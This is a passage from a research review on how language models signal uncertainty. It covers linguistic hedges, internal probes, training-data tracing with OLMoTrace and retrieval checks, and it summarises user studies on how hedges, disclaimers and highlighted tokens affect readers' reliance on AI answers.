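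A model might use hedges consistently even if it uses them differently from people. If "perhaps" always went with 80% confidence in one model, software could translate the word into that number. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets. It estimated internal confidence in a sentence from the share of further answers that did not contradict it, then averaged these estimates over all sentences with the same hedge.

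A translation like this would work poorly across subjects. GPT-5's average error was 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on other datasets. Gemini 3.1 Pro had lower errors, 0.08 and 0.12, but its hedges all corresponded to similar levels of confidence, so the confidence is easy to predict and the hedges are not very informative.

Most models ranked hedges in a fairly similar order across datasets, but partly because the ranking included sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan left those out, the average rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For such models, the presence of a hedge seems to carry more information than the choice between "perhaps" and "probably".

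Language models can struggle to describe uncertainty in words even when they are given the numbers. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, sets of probabilities from an imaginary forecasting system. The models had to describe how likely an event was, on a scale from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and how certain the forecast was. They usually chose the same words when given the same figures again, but they did not reliably choose stronger words for higher figures, especially when describing certainty. Supplying summary statistics did not solve the problem. Even a system that measured its support perfectly could therefore lose that information when a model put it into words.

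### Signals inside the model

As a language model processes a question, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Researchers look in these lists for features, which are patterns that respond to particular things. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that respond to familiar names. The model tends to say by default that it cannot answer, and these features suppress that tendency. This works when the model is asked which sport a famous athlete plays, but the model can recognize a name without knowing the fact requested. When asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he had not written.

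A known-name feature comes closer to measuring support than most methods do, because it responds to how well training has covered a person. But it covers the name as a whole, much as a nautical chart gives a whole zone one rating, while a reader needs to know how well supported a particular claim is.

Another approach is to train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal numbers and predicts whether its answer will be right. The probe learns from graded answers. Phillips and colleagues compared a probe with semantic entropy on trivia questions, using four small models.

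| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

Neither method was best for every model. Among Qwen's answers with zero entropy, which entropy could not tell apart, the probe often gave the wrong ones higher risk scores. Combining the two methods generally worked better than using entropy alone. On the questions about misconceptions in *The Confidence Manifold*, probes scored between 0.77 and 0.92, while semantic entropy scored 0.58.

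To build a probe, developers need access to the model's internal numbers and a set of graded answers. The probe may still fail on new subjects, where a warning matters most. Farquhar and colleagues found that a similar classifier did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions. Because a probe is trained to predict errors, a high risk score does not show whether the cause is missing evidence or something else, such as a slip in reasoning.

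### Tracing an answer to its training text

OLMoTrace searches the training data itself. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built it for OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes all its training text. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, that is 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. The system works in five steps:

1. It finds the longest passages in the answer that also appear word for word in the training data.
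2. It keeps the passages with the rarest combinations of tokens, about one passage for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each passage.
4. It merges overlapping passages and extracts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by relevance to the question and answer, and highlights passages more strongly when their documents are more relevant.

The search takes about 4.5 seconds because the developers have already sorted every position in the training text alphabetically by the words that follow it. Finding a phrase is then like looking up a word in a dictionary.

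Liu and colleagues suggest using the matches for fact-checking. A reader who sees a highlighted claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair can open the matching web page and judge the source. But they also warn against treating matches as supporting evidence or as the cause of an answer. A page may contain the same words in a story or a list of myths. Liu and colleagues measured how relevant the matched documents were, but not whether highlighted claims were true more often than other claims.

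Finding a match for each half of a sentence doesn't show that the whole sentence is supported. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) illustrates the matching process with a biography of Celine Dion, where one match ends at "Her career took off when she won the 1988" and the next begins at "Eurovision Song Contest". That sentence is true, but a model could also join two familiar fragments into a claim that appears in no document.

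Text without highlighting is as ambiguous as the blanks on the Berlin tree map. The training data may contain nothing on the subject, the same fact in other words, or even an exact match that the second step removed because its words were too common.

Small changes can break a match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace worked poorly on longer passages of computer code with renamed variables. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced OLMo-2-32B's answers to moral questions and found 86% of the matching text in the model's reasoning and only about 1% in its decision. Some of that difference is expected because decisions are short, but the decision is the part a reader would most want to trace.

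### Are the retrieved documents enough?

When a system uses retrieval, it can at least inspect the documents the model received. Even the top search result may not contain the answer, so the system can ask a second model whether the documents cover everything needed to answer the question.

The check has to cover every step. Sánchez describes an analyst who asks whether an investment fund may buy more of something it already holds. The answer depends on which version of the fund's rules was in force, the limit those rules set, and the fund's current value. Each fact is in a separate document. If the search finds only two of these documents, they are relevant but insufficient. The second model can miss the gap too, particularly if it fills in the third fact from its own training.

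A model can still answer incorrectly when it has all the documents it needs. Sánchez, who works at the AI company Toryx, gave six leading models 41 questions about invented financial documents and ran each question three times. In one version, the models had a folder with only the documents needed for the answer, and in the other, the folder also held many irrelevant ones.

| Model | Correct, needed documents only | Correct, irrelevant documents added |
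|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 82.9% | 78.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.4% | 77.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.4% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 87.0% | 74.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 85.2% | 67.5% |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 82.9% | 74.0% |

When given only the documents they needed, all the models answered every two-step question correctly, but their accuracy on five-step questions ranged from 55% to 86%. These figures come from an automatic grader. Sánchez found that some of the study's conclusions depended on how the grader marked answers, so small differences between models mean little.

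The folder contained the needed documents both times, so a perfect check of the folder would have passed every question, including the 11% to 17% that the models got wrong when there were no irrelevant documents. Checking only the passages a model opened would catch failed searches, but not mistakes in combining what it had read.

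## Do readers act on doubt expressed in words?

Hedges are the easiest signal to add to an answer. They need no legend or menu, and readers see them in the sentence they are already reading. Many models' hedges have little to do with whether the answer is right, but even accurate hedges would be useless if readers ignored them. In tests, readers respond much more to hedges on particular claims, such as "I'm not sure, but", than to standing disclaimers, such as a line under every answer warning that AI can make mistakes.

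### Eight medical questions

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested the effect of hedges in an experiment with 404 Americans, who each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. One was whether an adult who has not had chickenpox can get shingles. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional search engine. The researchers took these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, made small edits, and chose the questions so that four answers were right and four were wrong. Participants could look things up anywhere.

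One group saw unhedged answers, which all began with a plain "Yes" or "No". In two other groups, half the answers began with a hedge instead, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems like") or impersonal ("It's unclear, but it seems like"). A fourth group saw no AI answers. The hedges were placed at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others. The table gives estimates from statistical models that allow for differences between people and questions.

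| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Gave the correct answer | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to depend on the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Reported doing their own web search | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9% |

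People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the system less often and got more answers right than people who saw no hedges, and both differences were statistically significant. People who saw impersonal hedges also agreed less often and got more answers right, but those differences could be due to chance.

The improvement came from the questions the system got wrong. People who saw the system's answers without hedges answered 33.0% of these correctly, while people who had no AI answered 64.7% correctly. People who saw hedges did better than those who saw none, though still worse than those who had no AI. Hedges did not reduce accuracy on the questions the system got right.

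The evidence on whether doubt leads readers to check answers is mixed. The three groups that saw AI answers did not differ reliably in how often they opened the linked sources or searched the web. But in the first-person group, people reported doing their own search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. In the impersonal group, people spent 2.23 minutes on questions with a hedged answer and 1.84 on the rest. According to the appendix of *I'm Not Sure, But…*, 50 of the 94 people in the impersonal group opened no links.

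About nine in ten people in each hedged group said afterwards that they had noticed the hedges. Yet when the system hedged a wrong answer, people still gave the wrong answer about half the time.

### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

The experiment only weakly supports the common claim that first-person hedges are better than other hedges. The two hedged groups did not differ reliably in agreement or accuracy, but participants who saw first-person hedges were less willing to depend on the system.

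| Correct answers | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

Impersonal hedges made a bigger difference than first-person hedges on the answers that contained them. The first-person group had its largest advantage on wrong answers with no hedge, where it was right 43.6% of the time. The impersonal group was right 32.8% of the time on those answers, almost the same as people who had never seen a hedge. First-person doubt may therefore have made readers warier of the whole system, including its answers without hedges.

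Participants' comments fit this explanation. When asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group attributed this to the system's limitations, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often attributed it to conflicting information or a hard question. A reader who thinks nobody knows the answer has less reason to look for it elsewhere. Kim and colleagues also cite earlier research in which first-person messages engaged people more.

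The groups' hedges differed in more than the pronoun. Three of the eight first-person versions used "guess", as in "I'm not sure, but I would guess", while the impersonal versions always used "it seems like". Those three answers were all right, so "guess" could explain the extra errors that people caught only if it made them warier in general. Both kinds of hedge also removed the plain "Yes" or "No". For a question about which of two uses of a drug gained approval first, the hedged versions gave two dates and left readers to compare them. Some of the benefit may have come from making readers work out the answer themselves.

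Kim and colleagues could not rule out that people would behave differently when asking about their own symptoms or after using a system for months. Their system was also wrong unusually often and hedged at random. If hedges reliably marked wrong answers, readers might ignore fewer of them or trust unhedged answers more.

### What models know and what readers think they know

Readers usually overestimate a model's accuracy when its wording leaves out information it has about its own reliability. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested this with 301 Americans and three models. They calculated each model's confidence in its answers from its token probabilities. Participants saw each answer with an explanation, but without the confidence figure, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

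The table shows separation scores (0.5 is no better than guessing) when models wrote explanations in their usual style.

| Model | Questions | Model's confidence | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | Short trivia answers | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The readers did only slightly better than guessing. Their estimates were also poorly calibrated. To measure this, Steyvers and colleagues sorted estimates into bands and calculated

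error = Σ (n_b/N) × |average estimate in band b − share right in band b|

where n_b is the number of estimates in band b and N is the total. If 60 of 100 estimates average 90% for answers that are right 60% of the time, and the other 40 average 50% for answers that are right 45% of the time, the error is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.20. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, readers' error was about 0.29. People who thought they knew the subject well were no better calibrated than people who did not.

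Other participants saw explanations that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each came in a long version, a short version and a version with no reasons, which for GPT-3.5 were typically 115, 34 and 9 words long. Readers' confidence rose with each step up in stated certainty, as it should. It also rose with length, but longer explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones: the average separation score was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for those without reasons. The length of an answer therefore works against a hedge at its start.

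Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. Under their rule, an answer would say "not sure" when confidence was below one threshold, "sure" when it was above a higher one and "somewhat sure" in between. They had assigned the wordings without regard to the model's confidence, so they kept only the readers' estimates for answers whose wording happened to fit the rule. In this subset, readers' calibration and separation both improved for all three models, although their calibration generally remained worse than the models' own.

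This is a simulation, because nobody used a system that consistently matched its hedges to its confidence. Such a system might do better if readers learned to trust its wording, or worse if they stopped checking unhedged answers.

Participants also chose their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, and matched wording did not make those choices more accurate, even though it improved their estimates. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, people picked the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time.

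Readers who learn that an answer is doubtful still need a way to find a better one. Kim's participants did improve, probably because they could search the web. Steyvers and colleagues told people to rely on the model's reply and their own knowledge, and most of them knew little.

### Warnings under every answer

A standing disclaimer is the same on every answer, so it cannot show readers which part of an answer is doubtful. Several studies have also found that such disclaimers do little to change what readers think of the text.

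Metzger, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Empowering Calibrated (Dis-)Trust in Conversational Agents*, compared the effects of disclaimers and style on trust in a mock-up chatbot in an online study with 594 people. Telling people in advance that the chatbot might give wrong information did not change how much they trusted it. An authoritative style raised their trust, and people who trusted the chatbot more were more easily persuaded.

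Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *AI talking science*, tested a disclaimer that told readers the chatbot's training data were uncertain, which is closer to a warning that an answer has little support. The chatbot gave 508 people information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. *Always Check Important Information!* reports three more experiments with scientific texts, in which the type of disclaimer made no difference to how people perceived the text.

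Moving the disclaimer or printing it in bold may not help either, although the evidence is weak. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short passages of advice with no disclaimer, or with one in small type at the end, in bold at the end, or in a banner at the top. People rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them from 1 to 5, and its placement made no significant difference. But the average rating was 3.12 even for passages without a disclaimer, so many of the participants cannot have been rating the disclaimer's influence.

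One of Todkar's participants said that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased their confidence in it. A warning that raises trust would do more harm than good, but a few comments are too little evidence to tell how common that reaction is. In Kim's experiment, people who saw hedges rated the system about as honest as people who did not, which gives little support to the idea that warnings raise trust.

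Kim's experiment also shows how little a general warning can protect people. Everyone who would see AI answers first read that these might be inaccurate or incomplete "even when they sound convincing". People who saw no hedges still accepted most of the wrong answers. No group saw AI answers without this warning, so the warning may have helped somewhat. But hedges on particular answers improved accuracy among people who had already read it.

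### The vanishing medical disclaimer

Early chatbots often wrote that they were not doctors before answering a medical question, but this disclaimer has almost disappeared from models' answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions based on common web searches, asking each question three times.

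| Year of the models | Answers with a medical disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The downward trend is clear, but a different choice of models would have changed its slope. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and disclaimer rates differed widely between companies. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash included disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%. Among the 2025 models, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 included none.

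Sharma and colleagues counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. They did not count advice to see a doctor, which may be more useful to a patient. They also used the models through developers' interfaces, so the count leaves out notices that companies show on their chatbots' websites.

For medical images, they report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the second figure does not fit their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash added disclaimers to 68.8% of its answers about chest X-rays and roughly a quarter of those about mammograms and skin. Averaging the four 2025 models equally gives about 10%, which is still a decline from 2023 but a much smaller one than they report.

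Sharma and colleagues consider the decline a danger to patients and want every medical answer to carry a disclaimer adapted to the seriousness of the case. The experiments on standing disclaimers suggest that bringing back the old wording would help little. The old disclaimers were also poorly targeted, since GPT-3.5 Turbo added them to 80.7% of answers about mental health but only 0.3% of answers about drug safety and interactions, where a wrong answer can be very dangerous. Adapting the warning to the case is more promising because it would make the warning more like a hedge. The study did not count hedges, so it does not show whether models now express doubt in other ways.

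### Do people agree on what "likely" means?

A common objection to hedges is that people attach different probabilities to the same words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), for example, uses "likely" for a chance of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, found that people in 24 countries typically read such terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside the word brought readers closer to the intended meaning.

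People agree much more on how phrases rank by confidence. The readers in Steyvers's experiments ranked "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" in the expected order. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested many more phrases in a simulated trivia task and recorded how often people relied on an answer introduced by each one.

| Opening words | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
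| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, as they would be if 25 people had judged each phrase, so small differences mean little. For example, "I am sure it's" scored 84%, four points below "I'm sure it's". But the gap between "I'm not sure" and "I'm pretty sure" is far too large to be sampling noise. "Pretty sure" divided people most evenly, with about half taking it as a reason to accept the answer.

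These readers almost never relied on an answer after "I'm not sure", whereas Kim's readers still agreed with more than 70% of hedged answers. This may be because of what followed the hedge. The trivia task used phrases without real model output, while Kim's answers continued with several confident sentences and links to sources. In Steyvers's experiments, too, people trusted a hedged answer more when a longer explanation followed. Developers therefore cannot use results for a hedge on its own to predict how strongly readers will react to it in a full answer.

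The objection is a good reason not to use words for fine distinctions. If a system used "likely" for 70% and "probably" for 80%, many readers would not recognise the difference. Two or three clearly separated levels seem realistic, with numbers added where the exact chance matters.

### Will readers stop noticing?

People may also learn to skip hedges that appear all the time, as they skip cookie notices. This is plausible, but researchers have hardly tested it. Kim's participants saw four hedges in about 20 minutes. Steyvers's participants saw 40 answers each and responded to the wording on average, but one sitting is weak evidence of how people would respond after a year of daily use.

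Most of the evidence on repetition concerns disclaimers, and it conflicts. *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025) summarises earlier studies in which disclaimers often made no difference to experienced users, and others in which they made people more cautious and reduced over-reliance. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) suggests that disclaimers may work best for new users or in short sessions, and that systems could show them only when errors are particularly likely. This was a hypothesis, as the study put the same reminder to verify on all its advice and had no comparison group without it.

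If an AI system hedges every claim, readers cannot tell from the hedges which claims to check. Developers therefore have a reason to make it hedge selectively, even if readers never tire of hedges.

### The cost to correct answers

Hedges can also make people doubt correct answers. In a German-language thesis from the University of Vienna, *Vertrauen in Chatbots* ("Trust in Chatbots"), people trusted chatbots less when their answers were in the subjunctive, which German speakers can use to distance themselves from a claim. But the wording did not significantly change whether people went back to the text to check the answer or simply accepted it.

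Kim and colleagues found that a first-person hedge lowered readers' share of correct answers by 3.0 percentage points when the system was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the system was wrong. An impersonal hedge lowered the share by 11.7 points when the system was right and raised it by 15.2 points when it was wrong.

These figures allow a rough calculation of when a hedge is worthwhile. If an answer has a chance q of being right, a first-person hedge helps on balance when

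8.4 × (1 − q) > 3.0 × q

which is true when q is below about 0.74. For impersonal hedges, the limit is about 0.57. Half the answers in the experiment were wrong, so even hedges placed at random came out slightly ahead. On a system that is right 90% of the time, random first-person hedges would lower accuracy on the hedged answers by about two points, and impersonal ones by about nine.

The estimates behind this calculation are imprecise, and people who knew that a system was usually right might react less to its hedges. The calculation also treats both kinds of error as equally bad. Where over-reliance does more harm, as with drug doses, a hedge would be worth using well above 74%.

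## Does marking the doubtful parts of an answer help?

A system could mark the doubtful parts of an answer, for example by shading a name or colouring a number, because a hedge at the start does not show which sentences are doubtful. In experiments, marks have helped most when they fell on actual mistakes and people could easily check them. Shading words according to their probability did not help, and may have made readers more willing to accept the answer regardless of its content.

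### Four versions of the same answers

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three kinds of marks in an experiment with 192 people in the United States. Nearly all had a university degree, and none worked in medicine. They answered eight yes-or-no medical questions modelled on those in Kim's test of hedges, including the one about shingles. Each question came with an answer that OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini had written in advance. Four of these answers were right and four were wrong. Participants could open links in the answers or search the web.

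Everyone read the same text, but each of the four groups of 48 saw it in a different version:

- no score;
- one doubt score for the whole answer, shown as a percentage with a red bar;
- a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own doubt score;
- shaded words, with darker red for less probable ones and a slider to hide the fainter shading.

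People who saw no score agreed with the AI on 67.4% of questions. Those who saw shaded words agreed on 73.0%, a statistically significant increase. Neither the single score nor the scores for each step changed agreement reliably.

### More agreement, but no better judgment

More agreement would be welcome if readers had accepted more right answers without also accepting more wrong ones. One can check this by taking the percentage of right answers that readers agreed with and subtracting the percentage of wrong answers they agreed with. A reader who accepted every right answer and rejected every wrong one would score 100 points, and a reader who accepted everything would score 0.

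| Version | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 points |
| One score | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 points |
| Score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 points |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 points |

Shading raised readers' agreement with the AI by 5.9 points when the AI was right and by 5.6 points when it was wrong, so it did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

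The difference also determines accuracy in this experiment. Anyone who rejects a wrong yes-or-no answer has given the right one, and half the AI's answers were right, so

accuracy = ½ × [agreement when right + (1 − agreement when wrong)] = ½ + ½ × difference

Differences of 0.310 and 0.313 both give an accuracy of about 66%. Villavicencio and colleagues found no reliable differences in accuracy between the four groups, with estimates ranging from 61.7% to 65.7%.

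The single score had the smallest difference, though this could be due to chance. This is still surprising because the scores were fairly informative. The wrong answers had doubt scores of 87%, 75%, 55% and 42%, while the scores of the right answers included 21% and 7%. A reader who rejected every answer with more than 50% doubt would have caught three of the four wrong answers, but also rejected at least one right answer, which scored 52%. The people who saw these scores rejected only 45% of the wrong answers.

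Some participants may have misread the display, since "Uncertainty: 87.0%" is easily taken to mean that the AI was 87% sure. Others didn't trust the numbers, complaining that they couldn't tell where the scores came from or that the scores didn't match the quality of the answers.

### Fewer searches, mostly on right answers

The diagram of steps had a clearer effect on what people did than on what they concluded. People who saw it searched the web on 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2% for people who saw no score. They also opened links less often. Villavicencio and colleagues warn that readers may rely on such a diagram instead of checking the answer elsewhere.

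That is a real risk, but these people seem to have skipped searches mostly when the AI was right. They searched on 33.9% of the questions the AI got wrong and 15.7% of those it got right. Among people who saw no score, the two rates did not differ reliably. The diagram may therefore have helped people decide when to search, but they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

The diagram and the single score also made people less confident in their own final answers. On a five-point scale, average confidence was 4.25 with no score, 4.09 with one score and 3.96 with scores for each step. Since people got about a third of the questions wrong, this drop is probably an improvement. People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI more often than people who saw no marks, but the shading had no reliable effect on their confidence.

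### How far to trust these figures

The experiment cannot show whether shading failed because it marked single words or because it used a poor measure of doubt. The shading came from token probabilities, while the other scores came from asking the model for numbers. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that each level of detail needs its own method, and they compared the versions side by side to remove obvious contradictions. But the groups still differed in the measure and the display. The model is also old, and its doubt scores may be better or worse than those of current models.

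The rise in agreement could be a fluke. The researchers compared three marked versions with the unmarked one on about ten measures. With about 30 comparisons, one or two would probably look statistically significant by chance.

Some agreement rates also differ between the paper's text and one of its tables. The table gives 82.0% and 47.2% for people who saw no score, and 88.1% and 58.3% for people who saw shaded words. The differences would then be 34.8 and 29.8 points, which would make shading look slightly harmful instead of neutral. The text's rates, used above, are more likely to be correct because they average out to the paper's overall agreement rate, while the table's rates for people who saw no score do not. Neither set is evidence that shading improved judgment.

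The figures for opening links are less reliable than the search rates, which are consistent with each other. The paper reports that people who saw the diagram opened links on 31.8% of questions, but gives rates of 11.8% for right answers and 20.4% for wrong ones, which cannot average 31.8%. The results for confidence in the AI also conflict, since one analysis found it lowest among people who saw the diagram and another found it highest among them.

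### Marks on code that needs changing

An earlier experiment found that token probabilities can direct people to the wrong places. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, asked 30 programmers to correct three short Python programs written by Codex, an OpenAI model for code, with up to ten minutes for each program.

Each programmer corrected one program with no marks, one with marks on improbable tokens, and one with marks on tokens that programmers were likely to edit. To find the likely edits, the researchers had first had six other programmers correct each program, then marked any token that at least four of the six had changed. The two kinds of marks looked the same and covered almost the same amount of code, 205 and 203 characters in total.

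| | No marks | Improbable code marked | Likely edits marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Tests the code passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Marked tokens that people changed | – | 26.1% | 64.7% |
| Same tokens changed when unmarked | – | 23.2% | 46.5% |
| Usefulness of the marks (1–7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Programmers worked reliably faster when the marks showed code they were likely to edit than when the marks showed improbable code. It was less certain that they worked faster than with no marks, and the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. Marking code as a likely edit made people considerably more likely to change it, but marking improbable code hardly affected whether they changed it.

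One of the programs shows why. It was supposed to convert numbers to base 7 but added an extra 0 to every result. The edit marks highlighted only that 0, while the probability marks fell on correct words such as "if", "else" and "return". A programmer can often continue a program in several reasonable ways, so a token can have a modest probability without being a mistake. One participant said there were so many probability marks that "it was noise, so I completely ignored it".

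The edit marks were close to an answer key because they came from people who had already corrected the same code. A working tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody had corrected. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training one on records of programmers' edits, but their experiment shows only how useful good marks could be, not that a system can produce them.

Even good marks did not show people how to fix the code. One programmer didn't know whether to delete the marked code, add to it or rewrite the whole line. Deleting the extra 0 made the program pass all the tests supplied, but it still failed in a rare case. Three of the nine people who saw edit marks on this program left that error in, a similar share to the other groups. They submitted their code sooner, after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 9.1 minutes with probability marks and 7.5 with none. The researchers see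 this as a possible sign that people relied too much on the marks, but there were far too few people to tell.

### Red and green figures

Token probabilities worked better when only numbers were marked. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between two cars for a delivery business. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length.

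In the first experiment, 90 people compared cars using either an ordinary search engine or a tool built on a language model. Those using the tool took an average of 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 for those using the search engine, and did about as well on four ordinary comparisons. A fifth comparison depended on cargo space with the rear seats folded down, but the tool tended to give one car's space with the seats up. In that comparison, 47% of the tool's users chose the right car, compared with 93% of the search engine's users. The two groups nevertheless rated their results as equally reliable.

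In the second experiment, 120 people used a language model. One group saw a measurement in red if its token probability was 50% or less. Another group also saw the more probable measurements in green, and a third saw no colours. On a comparison that the model was likely to get wrong, 26% of people chose correctly with no colours, 53% with red alone and 58% with red and green.

The colours worked mainly by prompting people to ask again. Of the 19 people without colours who began by asking for the whole comparison, only 2 asked a useful follow-up question. With colours, 15 of 31 did. People with colours checked less often when they had less need to. On an easier comparison just before this one, where the first answer was usually right, 5 of 24 asked a follow-up.

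But the experiment's design made the colours unusually useful. The researchers gave the model the true measurements for every query except the first in the difficult comparison. Red marks therefore tended to fall on mistakes, and anyone who asked again was likely to get the right figure. In ordinary use, red could mark a correct figure, and asking again could produce the same mistake. Even with these advantages, more than 40% of people who saw the colours chose the wrong car.

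### Why the same measure helped in one study and failed in others

The appearance of the marks cannot explain these results. In the programming experiment, both kinds of marks looked the same, but only marks on likely edits changed what people did. Red marked low probability in both the medical answers and the car measurements, but it improved people's judgment only in the car experiment.

A better explanation is what the marks pointed to. When a model gives a low probability to a measurement, it has usually given substantial probability to other measurements, and at most one can be right, whereas the alternatives to an ordinary word may be synonyms. Shading every word therefore mixes doubt about facts with doubt about phrasing, and readers cannot tell the two apart.

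Shading can also miss a false explanation. In one of the wrong medical answers, the model wrote that regulators approved the drug dupilumab for asthma after approving it for a sinus condition, when the order was the reverse. It then wrote two paragraphs about why regulators might have put the sinus condition first. Once a model has written "after", every word of a plausible explanation can be quite probable. A reader would then see two lightly shaded paragraphs supporting a one-word mistake.

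Pointing to errors was not enough, however, or the single doubt scores would have helped more. Marks probably also help more when the answer is easy to check. A car buyer could get the right measurement with one more query, and a programmer could run tests to see whether a change had worked, but a medical reader had to find and interpret web pages about an unfamiliar drug. One participant reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right. None of these experiments varied how easy an answer was to check while keeping the marks the same, so this explanation is untested.

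### A ranked list of things to check

In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed a tool meant to show readers where to look and make checking easier. They first watched 12 daily chatbot users read long answers about people, events and scientific ideas that the users were unlikely to know in detail. The readers highlighted whatever seemed doubtful and explained what they would do about it.

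Some readers highlighted a date as doubtful, others a sentence or a whole passage. Sometimes they doubted how two facts fitted together. One reader noticed that an answer mentioned an observation in 1054 but put the first detection in 1968. Precise details often made readers suspicious, and so did vague explanations. Readers tended to search the web to check a name or date, and to ask the model again when a sentence was unclear. They wanted the tool to show the most doubtful parts first and to hide the details until they asked for them. These preferences are useful to a designer, but the study did not record whether the readers' suspicions were correct.

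U-Lens, a web-based prototype, highlights doubtful phrases, sentences and links between facts. It ranks them in a list beside the answer, using scores from a separate program trained to recognise unsupported claims. Clicking one opens a card that explains what might be wrong and suggests how to check it. One reader said the card for a sentence about someone's legal career had separated the city, the law firm and the number of firms into different points to check.

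The researchers tested U-Lens with 18 people aged 18 to 26. Each checked one answer using U-Lens and another using a simpler display, which used the same scoring program to label every sentence as having low, medium or high support. Participants had to prepare each answer for a teammate and could check only five items.

| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 28.8 min | 22.3 min |
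| Checks spent on items with no error (out of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgments about the checked items | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (0–5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |
| Mental demand (1–7) | 5.56 | 3.94 |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one in correct judgments. An average of 0.13 is possible with 16 participants but not with 18, so the figures for checks probably leave out two people.

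U-Lens was very good at directing people to errors, but people were much less good at confirming them. About 97% of the items they checked with U-Lens contained an error, yet after looking for evidence they were right only 72.5% of the time. Calling every item wrong would have been more accurate. Part of the shortfall may come from items they recorded as impossible to verify. Still, finding a doubtful claim and deciding whether it is false seem to be separate problems, and U-Lens mostly solved the first.

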